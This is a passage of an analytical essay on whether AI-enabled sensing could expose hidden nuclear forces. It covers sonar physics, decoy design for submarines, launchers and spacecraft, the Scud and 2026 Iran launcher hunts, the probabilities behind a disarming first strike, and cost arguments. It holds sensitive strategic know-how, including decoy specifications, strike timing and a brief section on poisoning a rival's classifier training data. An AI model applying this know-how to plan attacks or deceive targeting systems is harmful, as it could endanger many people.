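| Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | Under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | Just over 20 km |
| Philippine Sea | Various | 10 km | 7 km |
| Sea of Japan (sonar also at about 100 m) | 100 m | 10 km | About 45 km |

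The range shrinks slightly at other depths in the Sea of Japan. The simulation showed no significant change near Tenerife or in the South China Sea. Overall, warming shortens sonar range in four of the six areas, with some exceptions for shallow submarines.

The sea warms from the top, and sound travels faster in warm water, so it bends down towards the colder layers and away from a sonar near the surface. If the sonar's range falls from 60 to 20 kilometres as a result, a seeker needs nine times as many sensors to cover the same area. A missile submarine can stay deep to benefit from this, but off the Bay of Biscay it would become much easier to hear whenever it came up to communicate.

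The simulation uses the worst-case emissions scenario and assumes that background noise and technology stay the same. Since the losses mostly affect sonars near the surface, a seeker could recover some of the lost range by placing sensors deeper. Warming therefore helps hiders somewhat in parts of the North Atlantic, but apparently not in the South China Sea, where China is building much of its network.

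### Where geography decides

*Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026) describes Chinese submarine detection as increasingly layered inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Beyond it, China has fewer sensors, fewer patrol aircraft and less logistical support. Vice Admiral Richard Seif testified, according to Asia Times, that China is narrowing the American "stealth margin" with fixed and mobile sensors in vital chokepoints.

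This threatens American attack submarines much more than American missile submarines. Attack submarines would have to enter these waters to hunt Chinese missile submarines or defend Taiwan, while missile submarines can stay away, in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. If the seas near China became transparent to China alone, Chinese missile submarines would be safer and American ones about as safe as before.

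How easily a submarine can be detected depends on its noise as well as on geography. *Climate Change and Military Power* gives rough figures from open sources of about 95 decibels for American nuclear submarines, 110 for Russian ones and 110 to 120 for Chinese ones. If sound spreads equally in all directions, a sonar that detects a 120-decibel submarine at 10 kilometres would detect a 110-decibel one at about 3 kilometres and a 95-decibel one at 560 metres. Covering the same area would therefore take about 300 times as many sensors for a 95-decibel submarine as for a 120-decibel one. The ocean could become transparent for some countries' submarines but not for others'.

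Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, according to Stefanick. Analysts disagree about China's. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025) argues that no other country comes near the United States in quietness. The Maritime Executive quotes Chinese naval officers who judged that their submarines had an "extremely high" chance of being detected when leaving port. But Stefanick cites a retired American intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines in a crisis. Erickson expects the next class, the Type 096, to be China's first truly survivable one.

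Chinese submarines must pass through a few deep channels to reach the open Pacific, since the other exits are too shallow. These chokepoints matter less as the submarines' missiles gain range. Erickson reports that the JL-3 missile can fly about 10,000 kilometres, enough to reach much of the continental United States from suitable patrol areas. A submarine that can fire from home waters does not have to cross a line of enemy sensors. Bradbury and colleagues expect chokepoints to lose importance because seekers will be able to see everywhere. Longer-range missiles could also make chokepoints less important, but in a way that helps the hider.

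### Disagreements that better technology would not settle

Some of the dispute is about physics. Trials at sea could show whether a magnetometer can detect a submarine from 20 kilometres, or whether underwater links can carry enough data for a dense network. Both sides would know the answers at technological maturity.

Other disagreements are partly about dates. Stupples writes about the 2030s and Bradbury and colleagues about the 2050s, while Stefanick's main forecast runs to the mid-2040s. Submarines could stay hidden for the 20 years Stefanick's forecast covers and still become detectable in the following decade.

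Cost would still matter at technological maturity. If each sensor cost $1 million, a network covering 10 million square kilometres would cost about $39 billion with a sensor range of 10 kilometres, and almost $4 trillion with a range of one kilometre, excluding replacements. A rich state could afford the cheaper network, and an AI-led industrial build-up might make the other affordable.

The seeker must also keep the network working. Detecting a quiet submarine at 10 kilometres probably requires active sonar, and the hider can hear the transmitters and attack them. Stefanick's case is strongest in a long crisis or conventional war, when the hider has time to destroy sensors, jam signals and repair its own defences. But a seeker could build the network in international waters during peacetime, when sinking the sensors might start the war that the hider's submarines exist to deter. If the seeker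 then launched a surprise attack, the hider would have much less time to respond, and the network would have to work only until the seeker's weapons arrived.

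## Decoys and the problem of telling targets apart

A hider who can no longer escape notice can build *decoys*, cheaper objects that give the same signature as a real target. Even a network that detected every submarine in an ocean would still have to tell them apart from decoys. A decoy is a physical object, so unlike a false track caused by noise, it does not vanish when the seeker looks again. The seeker has to *classify* each object, that is, decide from its signature whether it is a real target.

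### How good a decoy has to be

How good a decoy is depends on the sensor and its distance. One measure of quality is the gap between the sensor's readings of the decoy and the real target, in standard deviations of the noise. If the gap is zero, no analysis can tell them apart. If it is one, a seeker who mistakes decoys for targets as often as targets for decoys misjudges 31 percent of objects. If it is four, the seeker misjudges 2.3 percent.

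Moving closer can quickly expose a decoy. When a telescope compares the heat of two objects against a steady background, the measured difference between them falls as 1/R², where R is the distance to the objects, so halving the distance quadruples the difference.

A decoy needs more detail to fool a sharper camera. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe two sets of satellites that the company Planet operates. More than 150 small ones photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres, and 21 larger ones can photograph a chosen place about six times a day at 0.5 metres. A missile launcher 13 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 3 pixels by 1 in the coarser images, so a plywood box of the right size might pass for it. In the sharper images the launcher covers about 26 pixels by 6, and the box would need wheels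 and a cab.

A seeker that looks more closely covers less ground. A camera with a fixed number of pixels covers only 1/64 as much ground when each pixel spans 0.5 metres as when each spans 4 metres. A drone can look even more closely, but the hider may see it coming or shoot it down.

### Ten launchers and ninety decoys

Suppose a hider has 10 real launchers and 90 decoys, and the seeker's classifier flags 95 percent of real launchers and 5 percent of decoys. On average it flags 9.5 launchers and 4.5 decoys, a total of 14 objects. It misses half a launcher on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

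The table shows how this changes with more decoys or a different classifier.

| Real launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Objects to attack with 90 decoys | Objects to attack with 990 decoys | Chance that a launcher escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 14 | 59 | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 11 | 20 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 42% | 48 | 426 | 1% |

The second row shows a better classifier. The third shows the original classifier with its threshold lowered to give the seeker a 99 percent chance of catching all ten launchers. At that threshold, the seeker must attack almost half the decoys, assuming that the classifier's scores for decoys and launchers follow bell curves 3.3 standard deviations apart.

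Extra decoys use up the seeker's weapons, but they hide more launchers only if those weapons run out. If the seeker faced 990 decoys and could attack only about 12 objects, it would have to raise the threshold until the classifier flagged only 75 percent of launchers, and it would miss two or three on average.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. If all ten launchers have the same new camouflage, the classifier may miss all of them or none. The average number missed could still be half a launcher, but one attack in 20 would leave the whole force intact.

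### Imitating a submarine

A decoy can easily match a submarine's loudness because submarines are so quiet. A source level of 120 decibels, at the loud end for modern nuclear submarines, is about eight millionths of a watt of acoustic power. A small drone with an underwater loudspeaker could produce that, along with the tones of the submarine's machinery. *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) recommends that the United States use such drones and notes that Russia is reportedly developing one. The drones could also carry sensors and weapons to help defend the real submarines.

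A magnetic decoy that works at long range is easy to make, because beyond about 500 metres a submarine's magnetic field looks the same as that of any magnet of equal strength. Closer in, the field reveals the shape of the hull. If the submarine's field were 40 picotesla at one kilometre, about 1.5 tonnes of strong permanent magnets could reproduce it at that distance.

Active sonar is harder to fool. An echo from a submarine 170 metres long lasts about 0.23 seconds longer than the pulse if the sound arrives end-on, and the extra time is less than a tenth of that if it arrives from the side. A drone that records the pulse and plays back a false echo sends the same sound in every direction, so comparing the echo at receivers in several places could reveal that its length doesn't vary with direction. The hider could counter this by towing a long string of loudspeakers behind the drone, but that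 would cost more.

A seeker could avoid having to tell the real submarine from decoys by attaching a beacon to it. Stefanick considers this very unlikely to succeed. The hider controls the port and can send robots to inspect the hull. A beacon strong enough for a distant seeker to detect would also be strong enough for the hider to find.

### Imitating a spacecraft

A coasting spacecraft is easy to imitate. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a black balloon 31 metres across absorbs about a megawatt of sunlight and radiates it as heat, matching the output of the one-megawatt craft in the earlier example. The balloon needs no power supply, and if it were made of film weighing 10 grams per square metre, it would weigh about 30 kilograms. It would be slightly cooler than the craft's radiators, but a coating that emits about a quarter less heat than a perfect radiator would correct that.

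The balloon's motion would reveal it as a decoy, because the pressure of sunlight would push something so light about 420 kilometres off its path in a day and 20,000 kilometres in a week. Seen from one astronomical unit away, the weekly drift could be up to 17 times the width of the telescope's blur spot. To keep the drift within one blur spot for a month, the hider would have to add about 9 tonnes of ballast, which is still little compared with a 1,000-tonne craft. The balloon would also fade as it moved away from the Sun, while a reactor's output would stay the same unless the crew reduced it to match.

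Once the craft fires its engine, the decoy must match its acceleration as well. A craft of mass m with acceleration a and exhaust speed v puts a power of

P = ½mav

into its exhaust. The one-gigawatt engine described earlier puts 700 megawatts into the exhaust and sheds 300 as waste heat. A decoy with a hundredth of the craft's mass could match its acceleration with only 7 megawatts of exhaust power, but then it would look far too faint. To match the brightness as well, it would have to give off the same 300 megawatts of heat, so it would need a power source about a third as large as the real one. If it also had to match the exhaust's speed and power, it would need the same mass.

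A hider in space would therefore do better to have one carrier release the craft and its decoys together, then let them all coast. The decoys would work until the real craft had to manoeuvre.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

The 1991 hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers produced no confirmed kills after some 1,500 strikes, partly because the attackers misidentified their targets. Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen's summary of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which appears in PBS Frontline's *ss-1 scud*, reports that aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers and special forces another 20 or so. Most of these attacks did destroy something, but most, if not all, of the objects now appear to have been decoys, ordinary vehicles such as tanker trucks, or other things that looked like Scuds. The pilots could not distinguish the trucks from launchers on infrared or radar.

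In January 1991 a British minister suggested that pilots might be attacking decoys made of cardboard and plywood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Decoys*. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) attributes the false targets both to decoys and to Iraq's habit of operating launchers in areas with many other vehicles.

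American analysts had worked out the likely launch areas from the missiles' range, and within a week they saw that the Iraqis were using only a few small areas. Even so, strike aircrews saw 42 launches and attacked a target after only eight of them. More than 80 percent of launches took place at night. A launcher could move 8 kilometres in ten minutes, which expanded the search area to about 200 square kilometres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

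The hunt may still have slowed Iraq's missile launches. According to the Pentagon, they fell from about five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterwards. The Defense Intelligence Agency found that Iraq also fired more slowly in 1991 than in its 1988 missile attacks on Iran. The agency thought the hunt might have contributed, but did not consider the figures conclusive because Iraq had different aims in the two wars. Slowing the rate of fire would matter much less against nuclear missiles than it did in this conventional war, since a launcher that can fire once may be enough.

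### Counting Iran's launchers

American sensors have improved greatly since 1991, but the recent campaigns against Iran have also produced uncertain counts. Israel hunted Iranian launchers during a 12-day war in June 2025, and its military claimed to have put at least half of them out of action. The United States and Israel attacked the launchers again from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire in April.

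The published figures for 2026 come mostly from anonymous officials. The Israeli claim from March appears in QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers*. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, gives American and Israeli figures for early April. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reprints a New York Times report on the American assessments from May.

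| Date | Who counted | Launchers Iran still had |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Israel | About 40% of an estimated 470 |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25%, leaving out those buried or sealed in tunnels |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half, possibly including those buried |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers (75% in a Washington Post report) |

Buried launchers could account for the whole gap between the two April figures, but not easily for the rise to 70 percent in May if the American count in April already included them. Iran may have repaired launchers or built new ones, or the earlier assessments may have counted decoys and damaged launchers as destroyed. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) mentions reports that some of the destroyed launchers were decoys. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability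 despite weeks of US-led strikes*, citing the New York Times, says that many of the sites attacked are believed to have held dummies. Neither gives a number, so it is impossible to tell how much decoys helped the launchers survive.

Tunnels probably mattered more. The Americans were short of bunker-busting bombs, so they often tried to seal the entrances instead, but Iranian crews could dig some out within hours. Iran's rate of fire was also a poor guide to how many missiles it had left. The Pentagon emphasised that missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent, but American officials also judged that Iran was saving its missiles.

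The uncertainty remained in November 2026, when American officials made a low-confidence estimate that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* quotes Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, as saying that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

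This should discourage anyone planning a disarming strike. Two of the world's best-equipped seekers controlled the air for five weeks and still could not establish how many launchers they had destroyed. A nuclear attacker would need less precision and could collapse tunnels more reliably, but it would have minutes instead of weeks and could not return to correct its mistakes.

### Geist's case for deception

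Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will strengthen deception as well as detection, so better AI will not necessarily expose nuclear forces. A seeker's AI relies on data, much of which the hider can influence. Fetter and Sankaran likewise expect the new technologies to offer ways to deceive an adversary as well as to track mobile forces.

AI could help a deceiver by driving hundreds of decoy launchers so that they move, park and send radio messages as real crews would. It could also test thousands of decoy designs against a copy of the classifier that the seeker is likely to use, and keep the ones that fool it.

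A hider can also corrupt the data that a seeker's system learns from. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "launcher" or "truck". Kallenborn suggests changing the labels on an adversary's training data, which could spoil every system that uses the resulting algorithm. Releasing doctored images might have a similar effect. Such an attack would cause shared mistakes, which are the most dangerous to the seeker, because a classifier that has learned to ignore a certain kind of launcher will miss every launcher of that kind.

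Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, to whom Kallenborn was replying, thought the seeker's data would be poor even without sabotage, since there are few pictures of mobile launchers and vast numbers of trucks. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because a seeker with capable AI can generate realistic training images and test its classifier on its own launchers.

Poisoned data is also a weak basis for a deterrent, because the hider cannot easily check whether the poisoning worked or whether the seeker has since retrained its system on cleaner data. Physical decoys are more dependable because the hider can examine them with sensors like the seeker's, as the US Navy examined its own submarines.

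### Whether many sensors make decoys too expensive

Kallenborn also sees an advantage for seekers. A swarm of drones can carry several kinds of sensor, and human analysts can check what the machines flag against satellite images, spies' reports and knowledge of how the enemy operates. A decoy then has to fool all the sensors and the analysts at once.

Combining sensors can greatly reduce the number of objects a seeker must attack. Suppose each sensor flags 95 percent of real launchers and 5 percent of decoys, and their errors are independent. Combining two of them in the best way gives the classifier in the table that flags 99 percent of launchers and 1 percent of decoys. To have a 99 percent chance of catching all ten launchers among 990 decoys, a seeker must attack 426 objects with one sensor, 68 with two, and about 10 with four.

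This limits what a decoy is worth. If each attack costs the seeker $20 million, a decoy that attracts an attack 42 percent of the time costs the seeker $8.4 million on average. With two sensors, that figure falls to about $1.2 million. With four, it falls to about $5,000, which would barely cover the decoy's materials.

The argument is weakest in assuming that all four sensors can tell a decoy from a real launcher. If the hider builds a decoy that matches the launcher perfectly on three of them, the seeker has only one useful sensor again and the decoy is once more worth $8.4 million. The argument therefore depends on whether a hider can match several signatures for less than that. On land this seems feasible, since a truck with the right shape, engine and radio lacks only the launcher's expensive missile.

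The hider can also make the real target resemble the decoys, which missile-defence engineers call *anti-simulation*. If a launcher looks like an ordinary lorry, every lorry in the country serves as a decoy. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) found in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods had worked especially well for long-range mobile missiles.

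Sonar may detect a submarine at 10 kilometres, but a magnetometer must be within about 1 kilometre to detect it and within 500 metres to measure the shape of its magnetic field. To use both, the seeker must send a vehicle to every contact, which takes time and exposes the vehicle to the hider's sensors.

A seeker who never loses sight of the real target can ignore decoys, so the hider needs time out of sight to mix the real launchers with the false ones. With six satellite passes a day, a launcher that moves 8 kilometres every ten minutes could be anywhere within about 190 kilometres by the next pass, if the roads allowed it. Planet's planned 30 passes a day would reduce that to about 40 kilometres, and drones or satellites that watched continuously would leave no gap on open ground. A tunnel with several exits would still let the hider mix them, because the seeker could watch every vehicle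 come out and not know which one carried the missile.

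## How much of a force must stay hidden to deter a first strike

A seeker who finds most of a hidden force may still be unable to disarm it. Suppose the hider has N submarines at sea and the seeker finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is

P(all found) = pᴺ

If a seeker has an independent probability p = 0.9 of finding each of N = 10 submarines, its chance of finding all ten is p^N, or about 35 percent. It will therefore miss at least one about two times in three.

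| Chance of finding each submarine | 1 at sea | 5 at sea | 10 at sea | 50 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

Having more submarines at sea protects a force well against a good seeker but poorly against a nearly perfect one. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea. Britain usually has one, so its deterrent at sea depends on the chance that a single submarine stays hidden.

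### When one flaw exposes every submarine

The formula assumes that the seeker's successes are independent. They are not if all the submarines share a weakness, such as a pump that makes the same tone in every boat or a code that reveals every patrol area. Let c be the chance that the seeker has discovered such a flaw and can use it to find the whole fleet. Then

P(all found) = c + (1 − c)pᴺ

Suppose a seeker has a 50 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all ten is then 0.1 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the submarines share a flaw that exposes them all, the chance of finding all ten rises to 5.1 percent. Doubling the fleet to 20 lowers the chance of finding them all only to 5.0 percent, because adding submarines of the same kind cannot bring the risk below the chance of a shared flaw.

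The hider may not know the flaw exists. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough can turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones without any visible sign. He notes that the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its fleet was to American trailing. Noisy machinery and tapped cables are the kind of weakness a whole fleet shares.

A second force of a different kind helps more than extra submarines do. If the hider also has missile launchers on roads, with their own 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that both flaws exist is 0.25 percent. This assumes the two flaws are unrelated, but a spy at headquarters could expose both forces at once.

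### How much retaliation is enough

Strategists disagree about how likely retaliation has to be. Optimists, as Press describes them, think a small chance of losing a couple of cities deters almost any rational leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence must also work on an enraged or desperate leader in the middle of a war, so retaliation must be close to certain and very destructive. Nearly all nuclear states have built their forces as if the pessimists were right. China was the exception for many years, but it has since moved towards assured retaliation.

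The optimists' standard is easy for a hider to meet. Even an attacker willing to accept a 50 percent chance of retaliation would need a 93 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines. An attacker willing to accept only a 1 percent chance of retaliation would need a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one.

Some planners would settle for *damage limitation*, in which an attacker that cannot destroy every weapon tries to destroy as many as possible so that it loses fewer cities. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this has long been US government policy, although most academic theorists doubt its value. When p is 0.9, one submarine in ten survives on average, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Damage limitation therefore needs good missile defences as well as good sensors.

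The attacker also must estimate p without a realistic test. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets that was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent success. An attacker who trusted such a figure would expect a 35 percent chance of finding all ten submarines, when the true chance would be about one in a million.

### Hitting everything at once

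To destroy a submarine, the seeker must find it and still know its position when the weapon arrives, and the weapon must work. If each of these has a 95 percent chance of success, the seeker has an 86 percent chance of destroying any one submarine and a 21 percent chance of destroying all ten.

A submarine's last known position quickly goes out of date. Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a one-megaton underwater explosion would destroy a modern submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. Suppose a submarine is moving at 5 knots and a sensor locates it to within 5 kilometres. If the weapons arrive ten minutes later, six or seven such explosions are enough to cover everywhere the submarine could be. After half an hour the attacker needs about a dozen, and after an hour and a half more than 30.

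The attacks must also happen almost together, because sound travels about 1,000 kilometres through the sea in 11 minutes and the first explosions could warn submarines far away. Optical satellites, unlike radar ones, need daylight and fairly clear skies, so even watching several known places at once is hard for them. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were in daylight under fairly clear skies at the same time for only 64 of 8,760 hours.

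Missiles in silos add a deadline because the defender may *launch on warning*, firing them before the attacking warheads land. To do so, its satellites and radars must detect the attack, its leaders must decide, and its crews must receive the order and fire. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile launched on a low, fast path from a submarine near the coast could hit targets 2,000 kilometres away in about 10 minutes. Pimpale cites a 2006 article in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to respond.

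An attacker can try to defeat launch on warning by firing from submarines near the enemy's coast, but those submarines must stay hidden where the defender can most easily install sensors. If both sides could reliably detect submerged submarines, this kind of attack would become much harder.

A mixed force makes a first strike harder to time. A hunt for mobile launchers may take hours, as Press points out, and would warn the silo crews. Striking the silos first would warn the launcher and submarine crews.

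### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence can make up for an incomplete first strike, but only if few warheads survive. Pimpale puts the American defence against long-range missiles at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If one submarine survives and fires 200 warheads, the defender would need ten interceptors per warhead, or 2,000 in all, for a 93 percent chance of stopping every one. This assumes the interceptors fail independently. If the submarine also released nine convincing decoys for each warhead, the defender would need 20,000 interceptors.

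Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles soon after launch, before the missiles release their warheads and decoys. Only the interceptors passing near the launch site would be in range. Pimpale also suggests that weapons in orbit could destroy a submarine within minutes of its first launch, because firing reveals its position. Destroying the submarine would save most of the attacker's cities only if the weapons arrived before the crew could fire the remaining missiles.

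Press thinks defences are becoming good enough to "mop up" a few surviving weapons, partly because the US Navy's newer radars are far more sensitive. But a state that feared such defences could go around them. Winter-Levy mentions Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo and nuclear devices smuggled into a country before a war.

### Getting the launch order

A submarine that no one can find still has to learn that it should fire. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and its amplitude falls by a factor of about 2.7 over a distance of

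δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

Here f is the frequency, σ is the electrical conductivity of seawater (about 4 siemens per metre) and μ is the magnetic constant. At 20 kilohertz, in the band that navies use to reach submarines, δ is 1.8 metres, so an antenna 10 metres down receives about 1/75,000 of the power available at the surface. At 80 hertz δ is 28 metres, so a signal can reach a deep submarine, but a frequency this low carries very little data and requires an enormous transmitter.

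A submarine can stay deep and float a wire or buoy closer to the surface to receive orders. Listening does not itself reveal the submarine's position, but the wire limits its speed and depth, and a seeker might detect the buoy. If the crew replies to confirm an order, the reply may reveal the submarine's position. Leaders may therefore have to give an order without learning which submarines received it.

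The land transmitters that send orders to submarines are also large and hard to hide. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could delay retaliation by submarines but probably not prevent it. Satellites can make the communication system harder to destroy. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a constellation of 30,000 would keep about two dozen high in the sky above any point on Earth. But their signals cannot reach far underwater, so a submarine would need an antenna at the surface. A launcher on land can receive orders more easily, an advantage that *The Standstill Conundrum* links to the Russian and Chinese preference for mobile missiles.

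If submarine crews have instructions in advance, an attacker cannot be sure of preventing retaliation by cutting communications. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. But if a crew may fire without a new order, a broken transmitter or a mistaken commander becomes more dangerous.

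### Whether technology is eroding survivability

Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy and sensing are making nuclear forces more vulnerable. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017), they estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. Two warheads per silo would therefore destroy 99 percent of silos. If failures were independent, the chance of destroying all of a hundred silos would still be only 37 percent, so their argument also depends on stopping the missiles that survive.

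They are more cautious about concealment, claiming only that hiding is getting harder, not that it has become impossible. They expect the strongest states to keep survivable forces while weaker ones struggle to do so.

The evidence on submarines is thinner. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War cases, which show how vulnerable Soviet submarines were but not how vulnerable modern ones are. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for doubting that American missile submarines would survive. Ludvik also points out that Lieber and Press's detailed study of mobile launchers covered North Korea, and that they conceded in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

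In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that deterrence will probably survive AI because the attacker must solve several hard problems at once, while the defender needs to spoil only one of the solutions. Many ways of doing that are cheap, such as netting over roads, decoys and faster launchers, so the defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's.

This argument is convincing against an attacker who needs near certainty, but weaker against one who would accept losing a few cities. It also assumes that the defender acts in time.

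### Whether the barrier was only cost

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that deterrence has held because a disarming strike was too expensive, not because physics made it impossible. Pimpale lists six requirements for such a strike: stopping launch on warning, destroying submarines, destroying mobile launchers, destroying silos, intercepting surviving missiles and overcoming the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In Pimpale's view, a state with a large lead in AI could automate much of the engineering and build what it needs cheaply.

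The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. In Pimpale's example, AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, so intercepting a missile becomes cheaper than building one.

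That is a hundredfold cut, whereas the article forecasts that costs will fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost as much as a missile, and the attacker would still be at a cost disadvantage if it needed several interceptors for each missile.

Cutting costs even tenfold would take more than cheap engineering. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold, because the other 31 to 51 percent of spending would remain. For a tenfold cut, the cost of making and launching the hardware would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

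Some of that is plausible. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Mass production would also spread design costs over more units. But in the longer essay, Pimpale calls mass production the biggest uncertainty, because much factory knowledge is unwritten and hard for AI to learn.

Cheap sensors would still be a serious threat. At a tenth of the price assumed earlier, a network with a 10-kilometre detection range would cost about $4 billion for 10 million square kilometres of sea. According to Fetter and Sankaran, American submarines could reach their targets from an area of 296 million square kilometres. Covering all of it would cost about $115 billion, which a great power could afford.

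Making the submarine 10 decibels quieter could cancel the saving, because the seeker would then need about ten times as many passive sonars. But the hider may not be able to quiet the submarine quickly enough.

Pimpale's casualty estimate is also too low for a complete attack. Pimpale expects a death toll in the tens of thousands because more accurate weapons could destroy silos with much smaller explosions. Fetter and Sankaran give a similar figure, 10,000 to 40,000, for an attack on American silos alone. But they add that bomber bases and buried command posts would still require large warheads, so a full disarming strike would kill several million people.

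### What cheaper satellites can buy

Pimpale proposes using large constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and underwater drones to follow them. The cost argument applies differently to the satellites and the drones.

Radar satellites have become much cheaper, but the cost of surveying a given area with them has fallen by half at most. A 2007 study for the US Congress considered large satellites at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million, although Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each surveys only about a hundredth as much area. Many small satellites do allow more frequent looks, which matters when hunting trucks. Cost was the main barrier to finding launchers on open roads, although Pimpale concedes that a defender could cover the roads with radar-blocking mesh within months.

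Buying more radar satellites would do little to help a seeker find slow, deep submarines, which make practically no surface waves. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, according to Fetter and Sankaran. A radar satellite might detect these in its close-up mode, but only if the seeker already knows where to point it. When the satellite scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse.

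Laser satellites support Pimpale's argument better, within limits. With the 10-metre strip described earlier, scanning 3 million square kilometres once a day would take about 500 satellites over the area at all times. Since satellites spread evenly around the Earth would spend only 0.6 percent of their time there, the seeker would need about 85,000 in total. That is roughly twice the 42,000 satellites SpaceX has planned for Starlink, so an AI-led industrial build-up might manage it.

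It costs less to dive below a laser's reach than to extend that reach. In clear water, a laser ten times as powerful reaches only about 29 metres deeper. A submarine can dive that much deeper at almost no cost until it nears its hull's depth limit, though at greater depth its antenna needs a longer wire to reach the surface.

Cloud is another obstacle. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. But if each of ten widely scattered submarines has clear sky above it half the time, all ten do for only about nine hours a year. Submarines in the same small sea share the same weather, so waiting would work better against China's than against America's. Drones could also keep trailing submarines found on earlier days. The plan would then depend again on the drones, the part that cheap production helps most.

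### When one side is ahead

Some of the reassurance about submarines depends on rivals keeping pace with each other. Fetter and Sankaran think it unlikely that one state will gain a lasting advantage, because a state that lags in one technology can compensate with another. But an attacker needs an advantage only long enough to prepare and carry out a single strike.

The Soviet Union was slow to quiet its submarines, which shows that a rival can fall behind for years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such "windows of vulnerability" could return if AI improves faster than states adapt.

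Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build a system for finding submarines in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven. If both sides started together, existing submarines would be exposed for one to five years before the new class was ready. The hider could shorten that period with decoys, deeper patrols and more submarines at sea. Pimpale also estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by only about seven months. That is too short for the leader to build the system before the other side has similar AI, unless better AI helps the leader pull further ahead.

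The hider might not notice the danger. Winter-Levy points out that rivals could see sensors spreading through the ocean but might miss a sudden improvement in how a state analyses data it already collects. The limits on detection make such an improvement less alarming, since better analysis cannot recover what the sensors never recorded. Secret hardware is harder to dismiss, and Pimpale suggests that a state could add a radar function to communication satellites without announcing it.

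A window can close without war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. Ludvik finds that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one has ended in a disarming strike, partly because of alliances, norms and the small power's conventional forces. These restraints are political, and a leader who feared permanent defeat by a rival's AI might ignore them.

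Pimpale expects states that fear losing their deterrent to act even before anyone completes the new systems, by expanding their arsenals, relying more on launch on warning and targeting the rival's AI and chip industries. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI similarly warns that countries would take high-risk steps to preserve their ability to retaliate.

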